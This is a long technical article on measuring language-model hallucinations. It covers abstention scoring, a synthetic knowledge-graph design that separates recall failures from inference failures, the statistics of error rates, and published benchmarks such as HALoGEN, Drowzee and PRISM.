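The last ranking uses a harder set of questions because Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could answer. The share of wrong answers fell mainly because the models answered more questions correctly, while the share with a partial answer or none hardly changed. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to about 57% (12/21) of the questions it did not answer correctly.

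Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. In two configurations, only 4% of the replies that were not fully right were wrong, and the rest were partial answers or abstentions. That percentage alone is a poor guide to quality, since a model can score 0% by never answering. The next-lowest figure, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Gemini 4 also gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, because of either its caution or a lack of knowledge. Its net score was at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so its accuracy can't have been much above 65%, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

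How often a model abstains can also change between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. A 90% threshold corresponds to a nine-point penalty, under which the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 would score about 52 if its accuracy was 65%. But the models' instructions did not mention a nine-point penalty, and Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often if they had. Open-rubric tests would measure whether it abstains more when the penalty is stated.

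## Building a knowledge graph that separates the error types

When a model gives the wrong city for Ada's employer, the cause can be a forgotten fact, a failure to combine facts, a false association or a guess. A tester can separate these causes by generating training text from a knowledge graph and training a model only on that text. For every question, the tester then knows whether the text states the answer, implies it or leaves it open.

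Researchers have run most parts of such a test. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) trained BERT from scratch on artificial triples that followed one of six rules, then asked it for conclusions left out of the training data. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on left-to-right models with randomly generated graphs, and Karmim and colleagues used English biographies. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proposes principles for testing programs that predict missing edges in a graph, and most of these principles also apply to language models.

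None of these studies covers every error type, so the design below combines their methods. The last column of the table lists the design's proposed additions, which have not yet been tested.

| Step | Published example | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Choose entities, relations and rules | Kassner and colleagues: one rule per data set | several rules in one graph |
| Compute everything that follows | Liu and colleagues: one round of each rule | repeat until nothing new appears, and record every derivation |
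| Mark each fact | Wang and colleagues: derivable or not | also mark undetermined facts and absent entities |
| Split | Karmim and colleagues: hold out questions and people | do this for every rule |
| Write several phrasings | Karmim and colleagues: five biographies per person | use both word orders for every triple |
| Train from scratch | Karmim and colleagues: GPT-2 models | repeat with several graphs |
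| Test single facts | Karmim and colleagues: both facts behind each question | ask for each fact in several wordings |
| Ask the probe questions | Karmim and colleagues: two and three hops | ask all types of question, and allow "I don't know" |

### Premises in, conclusions out

Hron and colleagues put all facts about a subject on the same side of their split so that deduction could not affect a test of recall.

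A test of inference instead puts Ada's birth year in the training text and her age in 2020 only in the test. Since no training sentence gives her age, a model that gets such ages right for many people must be deriving them. If it correctly gives her birth year as 1980 but answers "43" for her age, it has made an inference error. Under the split of Hron and colleagues, the model would have seen either both facts, so the test would measure recall, or neither, so it could only guess.

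The tester can't hold out every age, because the model would never learn what a question about age means. Liu and colleagues therefore require the training set to contain complete examples of each rule applied to other entities, with both the premises and the conclusion. They criticise an earlier benchmark, InferWiki, for putting all the conclusions in the test set.

### Choosing and marking the facts

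The example graph has 40,000 invented people, 2,000 companies and 20 cities. Every company has 20 employees, and every city has 100 companies. A model should be able to memorise a graph of this size, since the models of Karmim and colleagues memorised facts about 100,000 people.

| Relation | What follows from it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| employer, based in | the employer's city | composition |
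| mother | child | inverse relations |
| sibling | sibling, in the other direction | symmetric relations |
| birth year | the age reached in a given year | arithmetic |
| admires | nothing | whether the model treats every relation as symmetric |
| birthplace, programming language | nothing, though most people born in a city share a language | false associations |
| favourite dish | nothing, and the text gives it for only half of the people | guessing |

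Names in the graph should carry no information about the facts. Wang and colleagues turned a real graph of 310,116 triples into training text in three ways and found much clearer trends with random ID numbers than with English sentences. They suspect that real names contain clues to the facts. Using English sentences with randomly assigned invented names is a compromise between clean results and realistic text.

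A program then applies the rules until they produce no new facts and marks the answer to each possible question as stated, derivable or undetermined. For questions about absent entities, the tester makes up names that never occur in the training text. These names should consist of tokens that do occur there, or the model could identify the names as made up from their unfamiliar tokens alone.

Some derivable facts make poor test questions because the model can get them right without making the intended inference. The tester should drop any fact that can be derived in more than one way, since a right answer would not show which facts the model used. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Kumar, 2026) also dropped pairs of entities that a single relation linked directly. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to whole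 chains, and also excluded chains in which one entity's name contains the name of a later one. In the example graph, the first rule would exclude Ada if she was born in the city where her employer is based, and the second would exclude a company called "Lund Instruments" if it was based in Lund. For questions that ask for a whole path, Dai and colleagues removed test paths whose nodes appeared in the same order within a training path.

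### Holding out entities as well as questions

Half of the companies and their employees form an exposed group. The training text states the employer's city for 80% of the people in this group, and the tester holds out the conclusions for another 10% for tuning and the remaining 10% for the final test. Liu and colleagues used the same ratio and split the conclusions separately for each rule, so that the model saw examples of every rule. For the other half, the unexposed group, the training text states only single facts. No relation links people in different groups.

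The unexposed group is necessary because a model can answer questions about the exposed group without combining facts. If the text says that 16 of Birk's employees have an employer in Lund, the model can infer the same about Ada because she is their colleague, without using the fact that Birk is based in Lund. A model extended "speaks French" from Alice to Raul in a similar way.

The same problem may affect one of Kassner and colleagues' results. BERT completed only 0.01% of held-out two-hop facts correctly when each entity had its own random facts. Its precision rose to as much as 76% when the researchers put entities into groups of ten whose members shared their relations. They concluded that a model can learn two-hop rules if the facts have a rich enough structure. But the training data included 90% of the conclusions, so BERT could instead have copied the held-out facts from other members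 of the group.

A standard transformer will probably get almost none of the two-hop questions in the unexposed group right, as Karmim and colleagues found. To see which fact's lack of exposure causes the errors, a tester can also expose only one of the two facts in a chain, as in the four groups of two-hop questions described earlier.

### Writing the text and training the model

The two facts behind a test question must appear in separate documents, or the model may learn the direct link that Balesni and colleagues describe. A sentence such as "Ada works for the Lund company Birk" would even state the answer to a question about where Ada's employer is based.

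Each triple needs several phrasings in both word orders, such as "Cleo is Ada's mother" and "Ada's mother is Cleo". Otherwise the tester could mistake a recall error caused by word order for a failure to apply the inverse rule.

Such experiments take fairly little computing time. Karmim and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 124 million parameters, in about eight hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, and fine-tuning took another two. The basic version had 60 million tokens of text, which the model went through about 650 times. A tester can therefore train models of several sizes on several random graphs. Wang and colleagues found that larger models did not always reason better on a given graph and could overfit in long training. Saving the model at many points during training also helps, since the ability to combine facts can appear late and path compression can worsen over time.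 The tester should choose among these versions using only the tuning questions.

Next comes the test of single facts, which must cover the facts behind each probe question. An average over all facts can be misleading. In the breakdown that Karmim and colleagues give, the basic model named employers correctly 96% of the time but friends only 86% of the time. With the mixture of added text that gave the best two-hop results, accuracy on friends fell to 60%, while accuracy on employers was still 95%. Every two-hop question in that study went through a friend or an enemy. (The breakdown does not fit the 99% that the researchers report for all one-hop questions with that mixture, so its figures may not be exact.)

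### Controls

Each possible answer should be equally common in the graph. If half of the companies were in Stockholm, a model could get half of the two-hop questions right by always answering "Stockholm". With 20 equally common cities, always giving the same answer would get only 5% right. Facts should also appear equally often in the text. When Kassner and colleagues varied the frequency of facts, a very small BERT recalled about 80% of those that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times.

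**Relations without rules.** A model that applies a rule correctly may also apply it where it doesn't hold. BERT completed 98.4% of held-out symmetric facts correctly, but it also reversed nearly all the facts with random relations. Kassner and colleagues then added relations with clear evidence against symmetry, in which x pointed to y and y pointed to somebody else. BERT recognised only 14.85% of the held-out facts with these relations as non-symmetric. Testing only symmetric relations would have missed this error. BERT reads text in both directions, so left-to-right models may make this mistake less often. The example graph includes the "admires" relation to test for it.

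Models can also learn a simplified version of a rule. Liu and colleagues give the example of the rule that x is y's mother if x is y's parent and gave birth to y. A model that ignores the second condition will classify fathers as mothers. Replacing an entity with a random one seldom produces a test item that exposes this error, so they remove a condition from the rule, apply the rest, and use the false conclusions as negative examples.

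A model trained only on statements is unlikely to answer "I don't know", so fine-tuning should include examples with that answer. It should also include answerable questions about each undetermined relation, or the model may learn to abstain on every question about that relation, such as every question about a dish. Fine-tuning also needs questions about derivable facts, with their correct answers. Otherwise the model may learn to abstain whenever the text doesn't state an answer outright, which would look like a failure of inference.

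If a triple is missing, its truth is unknown unless something in the graph rules it out. If Ada has only one employer, "Corvo" is a false answer, but any definite answer about her favourite dish counts as a guess. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, once a large public knowledge graph, lacked a birthplace for 71% of the people in it, and Liu and colleagues put the figure above 93%. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) found that when evaluators treat missing facts as false, common ranking scores may rise only logarithmically with a model's true ability, so a real improvement can look insignificant.

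Some questions have several right answers. If Cleo has three children, the tester should accept any of them unless the question asks for all. All the triples for her children must be on the same side of the split. Hron and colleagues removed subject-relation pairs with more than 20 objects. For the rest, they measured how many of a model's answers were right and how many of the right objects it produced at least once in 16 attempts. For a question with n right answers, Kassner and colleagues measured the share of the model's top n predictions that were correct. For two-hop questions, it is simplest to use relations with one object, as Detkov and colleagues did.

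### What a wrong answer reveals

The type of wrong answer gives a clue to its cause. For the table, suppose Ada was born in Malmö and her employer, Birk, is based in Lund. Suppose Ada admires Nils, Nils admires Rosa and Rosa admires Finn.

| Wrong answer | Example | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity | "Birk", when the question asks for her employer's city | the model did not complete the second hop | ask where Birk is based |
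| Node several hops away | "Finn", when the question asks whom Ada admires | path compression | compare errors at each distance with chance |
| Most common object | "Stockholm", in a graph where most companies are there | a frequent answer replaced the right one | train on a graph with equally common cities |
| Associated implication | "Malmö", when the question asks for her employer's city | a false association between birthplace and workplace | reassign the birthplaces and retrain |
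| Right type but random | "Uppsala", which has no link to Ada or Birk | the model guessed a city | see whether errors are spread evenly over the cities |

Most of these errors also occur in models trained on ordinary text. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 two-hop examples to see how Llama 2 7B went wrong when it knew both facts. In 36% of cases, it returned the bridge entity, such as "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship. In another 14%, it gave something closely linked to the bridge entity, such as Los Angeles instead of the capital of the United States.

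In 12%, it seemed to go straight from the subject to an associated answer. For example, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy" instead of the expected "England". In 15%, the answer had the right type but little apparent connection to the bridge. The remaining 23% fit none of these groups.

A single wrong answer can't prove its cause, because a random guess sometimes matches the signature of another error type. Suppose a model names the wrong city 360 times, with 19 wrong options for each question. If it guessed evenly among them, about 19 of its answers would be the person's birthplace by chance. Finding 80 would be good evidence of a false association. The best check is to reassign the birthplaces at random, train a second model and see whether its wrong answers change to match the new birthplaces.

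These signatures also depend on letting the model answer freely. If a multiple-choice question lists only cities, a model that gets no further than Birk still has to choose a city, and its error looks like a random guess.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 two-hop questions, one for each company in the exposed group, and the model never abstains. These invented results show how to separate recall from composition:

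| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single facts known | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| At least one fact missing | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The compositionality gap is 360/600, or 60%. Of the 740 errors, 380 go with missing recall and 360 with composition.

If the model learned every missing fact but its gap stayed at 60%, it would still get 600 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so better recall would remove only 140 errors, not 380. If it combined facts perfectly but recalled no more of them, 360 errors would disappear.

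Some of the 240 right answers may be lucky. Let s be the share of questions on which the model really combines the facts, and g the chance of guessing correctly when it doesn't. The observed share of right answers, p, is then s + (1 − s)g, which gives:

s = (p − g)/(1 − g)

Here p is 240/600, or 0.40, and g is 0.05 because there are 20 equally common cities. The corrected success rate is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95, or 37%. The second row of the table supports this value of g, since the model correctly answered 20 of the 400 questions with a missing fact, or 5%.

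The formula assumes that the model guesses a city whenever it fails to combine the facts. An answer that isn't a city, such as "Birk", can't be right by luck. If only 200 of the 360 wrong answers were cities, we would expect about 200/19, or 11, lucky answers. The corrected success rate would then be about 229/600, or 38%.

Lucky guesses on the single-fact questions can cause a larger bias. They place a two-hop question in the first row even though the model lacks one of the facts it needs. The model then usually gets the two-hop question wrong, which makes the gap look too large.

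Suppose the tester asks where each company is based and offers four cities to choose from. Suppose also that the model knows everybody's employer, so all 400 questions in the second row are there because it chose the wrong city. A guess is wrong three times in four, so 400 wrong choices imply that the model didn't know about 533 of the facts and guessed 133 of them correctly. It therefore knew both facts for only 467 of the 600 questions. In the two-hop test, it would get about 127 of the 133 lucky cases wrong. That leaves 233 composition errors among 467 questions, a true gap of 50% instead of 60%.

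Asking for each fact in three wordings greatly reduces this bias. If the guesses are independent, only one unknown fact in 64 passes all three checks, and the measured gap falls to about 51%. But a model may repeat the same guess, so the tester should also change the order and choice of options. Free answers also reduce the bias. With 20 cities to guess from, even a single wording would overstate the gap by only about 2.4 percentage points.

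Stricter checks can also exclude questions whose facts the model knows. If a model answers each wording of a known fact correctly 95% of the time, it passes all six checks for a two-hop question only 74% of the time. The remaining questions may concern the facts it knows best, so the gap could look too small. The tester should report the gap with one wording and with three.

If the model may abstain, the tester should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose 60 of the 360 failures were "I don't know". The model would still have failed to combine the facts in 360 of the 600 cases (60%), but it would have hallucinated in 300 (50%). For undetermined facts and absent entities, the main score is the share of questions that get a definite answer. To measure a false association, the tester can apply the guessing formula to the share of answers that match the association.

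### How many questions to ask

For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 60% gap on 600 questions, this gives an interval of 56% to 64%. The interval for the corrected success rate is about 33% to 41%. Small tests are much less precise. Yavuz found a 40% gap on 20 chains for Qwen3-1.7B. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of about 22% to 61% for that gap.

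A question is usable for measuring the gap only if the model knows both facts. Measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 usable questions. If the model knows both facts in 60% of cases, the tester needs about 640 questions in total, or about 1,780 to measure the gap to within 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models with gaps of 60% and 50%, the tester needs about 385 usable questions per model. If the gaps are 60% and 55%, this rises to about 1,530 per model.

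These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If 20 questions are about employees of Birk, the model may get all of them wrong because of a single error about Birk. With 20 questions per company and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, 600 questions give as much information as 600/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 125, independent ones. The interval for the gap widens to about 51% to 69%. This is why the example uses one question per company.

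A confidence interval calculated over the questions also doesn't measure how much the result would change with another graph or training run. Karmim and colleagues averaged over five runs, but these differed only in fine-tuning and evaluation. The tester should repeat the whole experiment, generating a new random graph each time, and report how much the gap varies.

In a large test, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Kumar tested a system on 69,855 two-hop questions. The system did significantly better than chance in three of five runs, although it got only about 0.017% of the questions right on average.

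When comparing models, Yang and colleagues use only questions for which every model can recall both facts. Otherwise, a model that can recall more obscure facts would be tested on harder questions. Scores also depend on the mix of question types. In their tests, the best models combined facts without writing out the steps more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

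### Finding the hop that fails

Once the tester knows that a model has both facts, putting them in the prompt can help to show where the model fails to combine them. Detkov and colleagues tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of Wikidata facts, with reasoning switched off. When the facts were in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. When the models had to recall the facts, they answered only 37% to 64% correctly, although they had answered all the single-fact questions correctly. The models could therefore follow a two-hop question but had difficulty using facts from memory.

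The models also did poorly on longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. At six hops, Kimi got 29% right, and the other two did no better than chance. The form of the facts also matters. When Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random graph as a list of edges, the models could almost always name a neighbour of a node, but they named a node exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding such a node is harder than following a chain because the model has to choose among many paths and rule out nodes that are also direct neighbours.

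A tester could go further and put only one of the two facts in the prompt:

- If the model succeeds when the prompt says that Birk is based in Lund, it has probably found Birk but cannot recall Birk's city during the second hop. The prompt should also give the cities of other companies, or the model could simply copy "Lund".
- If it succeeds only when the prompt says that Ada works for Birk, it probably fails to find Birk in time or in a form it can use.
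- If it fails even with both facts in the prompt, it may not understand the question or be able to follow a chain at all.

Small models trained only on biographies may fail all of these tests because they have never learned to use a prompt. Their training text should therefore include some passages followed by questions about them, and the names in these passages should appear nowhere else.

Kumar located the failing hop in another way, using a memory that stores a whole knowledge graph in one vector. This system isn't a language model, but its hops are easy to test separately. One version found a correct bridge entity 84.5% of the time, yet its two-hop answers were almost always wrong, even when it had the right bridge. When Kumar tested the second facts on their own, the system got only 7.0% of them right, compared with 26.7% of ordinary facts. Much of the apparent failure to combine facts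 was therefore poor recall of the facts the chains needed. Poor recall can't explain all of it, though, because two-hop accuracy with the right bridge was far below 7%.

A tester can look for the bridge entity in a language model's hidden states. Li and colleagues did this for one example of each type of error. When Llama 2 answered "France" instead of naming its head of state, France appeared in the middle layers, but only weakly. When it answered with a large American city instead of Washington, the United States appeared only in the last layer, too late for a second hop. When it gave a random answer of the right type, the bridge entity never clearly appeared.

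The tester should also change the bridge and see whether the answer changes, because finding the bridge does not prove that the model uses it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes such a test, in which researchers swapped hidden states for the same bridge entity between different contexts. They also replaced the state of the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer. This ensured that the right answer was not already stored there, so the network had to work it out from the new bridge state.

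## Testing models whose training data are unknown

The design in the previous section works because the tester writes the training text. Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot be certain whether the data contain an answer, imply it, or do neither.

Questioning a model recovers only part of this information. If the model correctly names Ada's employer and Birk's city when each question is asked in several wordings, it has learned both facts, whatever the source. But questions can't establish that no single sentence in the training data links Ada's employer to Lund. If one does, a right answer may come from recall, and a wrong one is by definition a recall error. If the model can't name Birk's city, its answers don't show whether the fact was missing from the training data or was there but not retained.

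### Questions whose answers nobody seems to have written down

Yang and colleagues tried to find real two-hop questions whose answers no training document states. One of their examples is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. This would be a poor test question, because Johansson is American and a model could get "United States" from her name alone.

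About 100,000 questions were built, each from a pair of Wikidata triples. The questions avoid relations that tend to link the first and last entities directly, such as those connecting a novel to the creator of its main character. They also avoid names that give away the bridge entity that joins the two triples, such as "University of Washington" in a question about a university's country. The questions were then checked against 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. Every question whose first and last entities appeared in the same document under any of their known names was dropped, which left 7,232 questions.

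The filter is strict, since two names can appear in the same document without any stated connection between them. The filter can't cover private data, but high scores on some question types persisted when the researchers extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.

Leaving out such precautions makes a large difference. In Press and colleagues' celebrity questions, 85% of the pairs of first and last entities appeared together in at least one document in Dolma, a public training collection. Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of relations but without the precautions, and models appeared to combine facts about three times as often on that set.

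A model can also guess the answer from the wording of a question. The researchers therefore asked each question again with the specific information removed, for example "in the year the person was born". If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded answers that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity.

They tested 41 models, the best of them from 2024. The table shows how often two of these models, when they knew both facts, answered a two-hop question correctly without writing out the steps.

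| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4o combined the facts 92.8% of the time.

These scores are out of date, since newer models did much better in the January 2026 test described earlier, which used numbers as bridges. But the difference between countries and years still matters for test design. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about a country often appear together in pretraining data. Their filter drops a question if the university and the national anthem it asks about appear in the same document. But the training data may still contain many texts that name another person or place from the country and then mention the anthem.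 A right answer is therefore good evidence that the model combined two facts, but weak evidence that it could combine facts that rarely appear together in text.

### Searching public training data

A few developers publish their models' training data. Yang and colleagues used one of these models, OLMo 7B, to test whether latent composition can arise in ordinary pretraining. They had 557 saved versions of the model and every training sequence in order, so they could confirm that the first and last entities of a question had never appeared in the same sequence. For 110 two-hop questions, the model knew both single facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The number of correct answers is small, but hardly any other evidence from ordinary text is as well controlled.

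Public data also let researchers look for the source of a wrong answer. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. For GPT-4, the share of false or unsupported statements ranged from 3% in summaries to 86% on yes-or-no questions such as whether a number is prime. They then searched training collections and sorted a sample of the errors into three types:

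- Type A: the right fact is in the data, so the model misremembered it.
- Type B: the data contain the wrong fact, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: the data contain neither, so the model made something up.

In one task, models wrote Python programs that imported packages missing from the official package index. Many of the names did occur in training collections:

| Model | Collection searched | Non-existent packages found there |
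|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Ravichander and colleagues searched OLMo's own training data, but for the other models they searched public collections that may resemble what the developers used. A match doesn't mean that the collection contains a falsehood, because some of the names belonged to modules inside someone's own project, to discontinued packages or to functions within other packages. Others, such as "my_class", look like placeholders.

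Other tasks gave different results. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, C4 often contained a Wikipedia article that named the right one (type A). When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models had apparently not copied those meetings from existing text.

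The three types do not separate recall from inference, though. For the invented meetings, Ravichander and colleagues counted an error as type A if the data gave the birth and death dates of both people. But a model has to compare those dates to infer that the two never met, so if it can recall the dates, its mistake is an inference error. Type C has a similar problem, because a fact that is absent from the data may still follow from other facts there. The researchers acknowledge that they searched only for facts as the models had worded them, and leave implied facts to future work.

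A tester can make the distinction with more searches and two questions to the model. For the city of Ada's employer, the tester would first search for text that links Ada's employer directly to Lund, then for text that links Ada to Birk and Birk to Lund, and finally ask the model separately who employs Ada and which city Birk is in. A search for names will miss some passages that use pronouns or descriptions instead.

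### Deriving questions from a public knowledge graph

One can also start from facts that a large model has probably seen and work out what follows from them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, took about 1.65 million triples on 54,483 entities from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Their tool, also called Drowzee, applies five kinds of rule using Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction:

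| Rule | From the graph | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | a triple is true | its denial is false |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is different from Haruki Uemura | Uemura is different from Murakami |
| Inverse | Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami | "Murakami was influenced by Brautigan" and the reverse wording are both true |
| Transitivity | Murakami is located in Kyoto, and Kyoto in Japan | Murakami is located in Japan |
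| Composition | two people's lists of awards have an item in common | the two people share an award |

The tool produced 7,200 yes-or-no questions in nine subject areas. Models could also answer "I don't know", which counted as correct, and they had to reason step by step and list the facts they used. GPT-4 hallucinated on 24.7% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 42.1%, and the worst of the six models, all of which are now old, on 59.8%. Questions generated with the transitivity rule caused the most hallucinations.

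One question was whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi took part in the same war. Both served in the First World War. Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes, but it wrote that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars. Scoring only the yes-or-no answer would have missed this error.

Drowzee extracts triples from the model's written reasoning and compares them with the triples behind the right answer. It divides the number of items the two sets share by the number of distinct items across both sets, and flags a hallucination if the result is below 0.8. It treats mismatched relations as a sign of bad inference and mismatched entities as a sign of false knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute about half of the hallucinations to bad inference and about 40% to false knowledge, with some showing both.

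That division is rough. The researchers did not ask about the single facts separately, so they couldn't tell whether a model knew them. The answer "Birk is based in Malmö" contains a wrong entity whether the model never learned Birk's city or confused it with another while reasoning. The formula can also penalise a good answer. If a model lists both relevant facts and a third true one with a different relation, the overlap is 2/3, which is below the threshold. Li and colleagues chose the threshold using 270 answers, all of which it classified correctly, but they report that GPT-4 was only about 71% accurate at sorting hallucinations by type.

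The method also does not establish that an answer has to be inferred rather than being stated in the training data. A conclusion can be missing from the graph and still appear on thousands of web pages, as Murakami's connection with Japan surely does. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up, allows automatically generated rules as well as predefined ones, which makes it easier to produce many questions but does not solve this problem.

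### Wrong and missing entries in the graph

A false triple produces false conclusions. Li and colleagues accidentally illustrate this when explaining the negation rule. They start from a triple in which Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, and derive that it is false to say he did not. Bob Dylan won that year, and elsewhere they use the same claim about Murakami as an example of a hallucination. A test built on that triple would mark a correct answer as wrong.

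The risk of relying on a false triple grows with the length of the chain. If 2% of triples are false and the errors are independent, about 4% of conclusions drawn from two triples rest on at least one false triple (1 − 0.98²), as do about 6% of those drawn from three. This hardly matters when a model fails a quarter of the questions, but when it fails only 5%, most of its apparent hallucinations could be mistakes in the answer key. A tester should therefore check by hand the triples behind every apparent error and a sample of those behind right answers.

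Missing triples cause a different problem, because Prolog returns "no" for anything it cannot derive (the closed world assumption). If the graph lacks one of Dylan's awards, Prolog may wrongly return "no" when asked whether Dylan and another writer have an award in common. A "yes" is safer, because adding the missing award would not change it, unless the "yes" depends on a rule that requires some fact to be absent. Drowzee also allows such rules.

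If every correct answer were "yes", a model that always agrees would get a perfect score, so a test also needs questions whose answer is reliably "no". Drowzee creates some of these by reversing the wording of a derived fact. For example, it turns the fact that Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease can share symptoms into the question of whether their symptoms are totally different. The correct answer is "no" even if the graph is missing other facts.

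### Invented facts in the prompt or in fine-tuning

If the facts are invented, the tester knows that no document states the conclusion. The tester can put these facts in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them, but the two tests measure different abilities.

If the facts are in the prompt, the model only has to find them and apply the rule. Detkov and colleagues' models did this perfectly on two-hop chains but often failed when they had to recall the facts. Success when the prompt supplies the facts is poor evidence that a model can draw inferences from memory. Failure is more informative because it suggests that the model can't apply the rule or can't interpret the question.

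A prompt can also give too little information to determine the answer. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of wildfires from 2023, most of them undated, and asked whether the first one listed was the earliest. The model answered yes on the grounds that the list was in chronological order, although the prompt did not include that information. Models can also misread the text they are given. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83% came from mishandling the source text and 17% from adding outside facts.

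The names in the prompt should be invented too, or the facts may conflict with what the model learned in training. In one example, a passage gave Albert Einstein's birthplace as Paris. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that he was born in Ulm, but answered "Paris", following the passage. The answer alone would not show whether the model had failed to learn the fact or had learned it but followed the passage.

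Fine-tuning is closer to the situation of interest because the model has to retrieve the facts from its parameters, but it also changes the model. Yang and colleagues avoided it partly because earlier studies had found it can cause hallucinations and make models worse at learning and using facts. They also wanted to know what models learn to do in ordinary training, which a fine-tuned model cannot show directly.

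This makes failures hard to interpret. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could not combine two invented facts from separate documents, but one of them sometimes succeeded when the second fact was real. A tester who had tried only invented facts might have concluded that the model could not combine facts at all. Pairing an invented fact with a real one is probably the better test, because the invented fact ensures that nobody has written down the conclusion, and the model learned the real fact in the usual way.

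### PRISM

The methods so far produce questions of one or two kinds. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,448 items in 65 tasks, meant to diagnose four kinds of error with separate questions for each.

| Kind of error | Items | What the model should fail to do | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 2,078 | recognise that it lacks a fact | fictional things, private information, recent events, specialist facts |
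| Wrong knowledge | 1,933 | recall a fact correctly | common misconceptions, entities that share a name |
| Reasoning | 2,995 | combine facts that it has | logic, mathematics, code, summaries, chains of triples |
| Instruction following | 2,442 | keep to the user's constraints | length limits, data formats, a required language |

Language models put 33,334 candidate items into a standard format, looked for supporting evidence, assigned each item to one kind of error and scored its quality. Two panels of 40 human experts then reviewed the items that remained, one for the two kinds of knowledge error and the other for reasoning and instructions.

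Wu and colleagues tested 24 models, the newest from late 2025. The table gives error rates for six of them. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
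| Qwen3-235B | 17.4% | 7.0% | 25.9% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 54.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |

Wu and colleagues call these hallucination rates, but each is 100% minus the model's score, so a program that doesn't run and a reply that breaks a ban on commas both count as hallucinations. The separate columns are still useful. For example, Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest reasoning errors of all 24 models, but about twice as many errors as Llama 3.3 70B on questions about missing knowledge.

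Each column probably does not isolate one cause, because a language model assigned the labels by reading each question and predicting what kind of mistake a model would make on it. Its instructions class a question about why hurricanes rotate counterclockwise in the Northern Hemisphere as a test of wrong knowledge, but a small model might instead get it wrong because it never learned the reason. Distinguishing these causes would require testing what each model knows.

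The questions about recent events will also go out of date. They come from material published between March and November 2025, and the expected answer is that the model has no information. A newer model that has learned about an event and answers correctly would lose points. Wu and colleagues suggest updating the questions regularly. They also concede that some of the tested models may already have seen the material, because not all developers disclose when their models' training data end.

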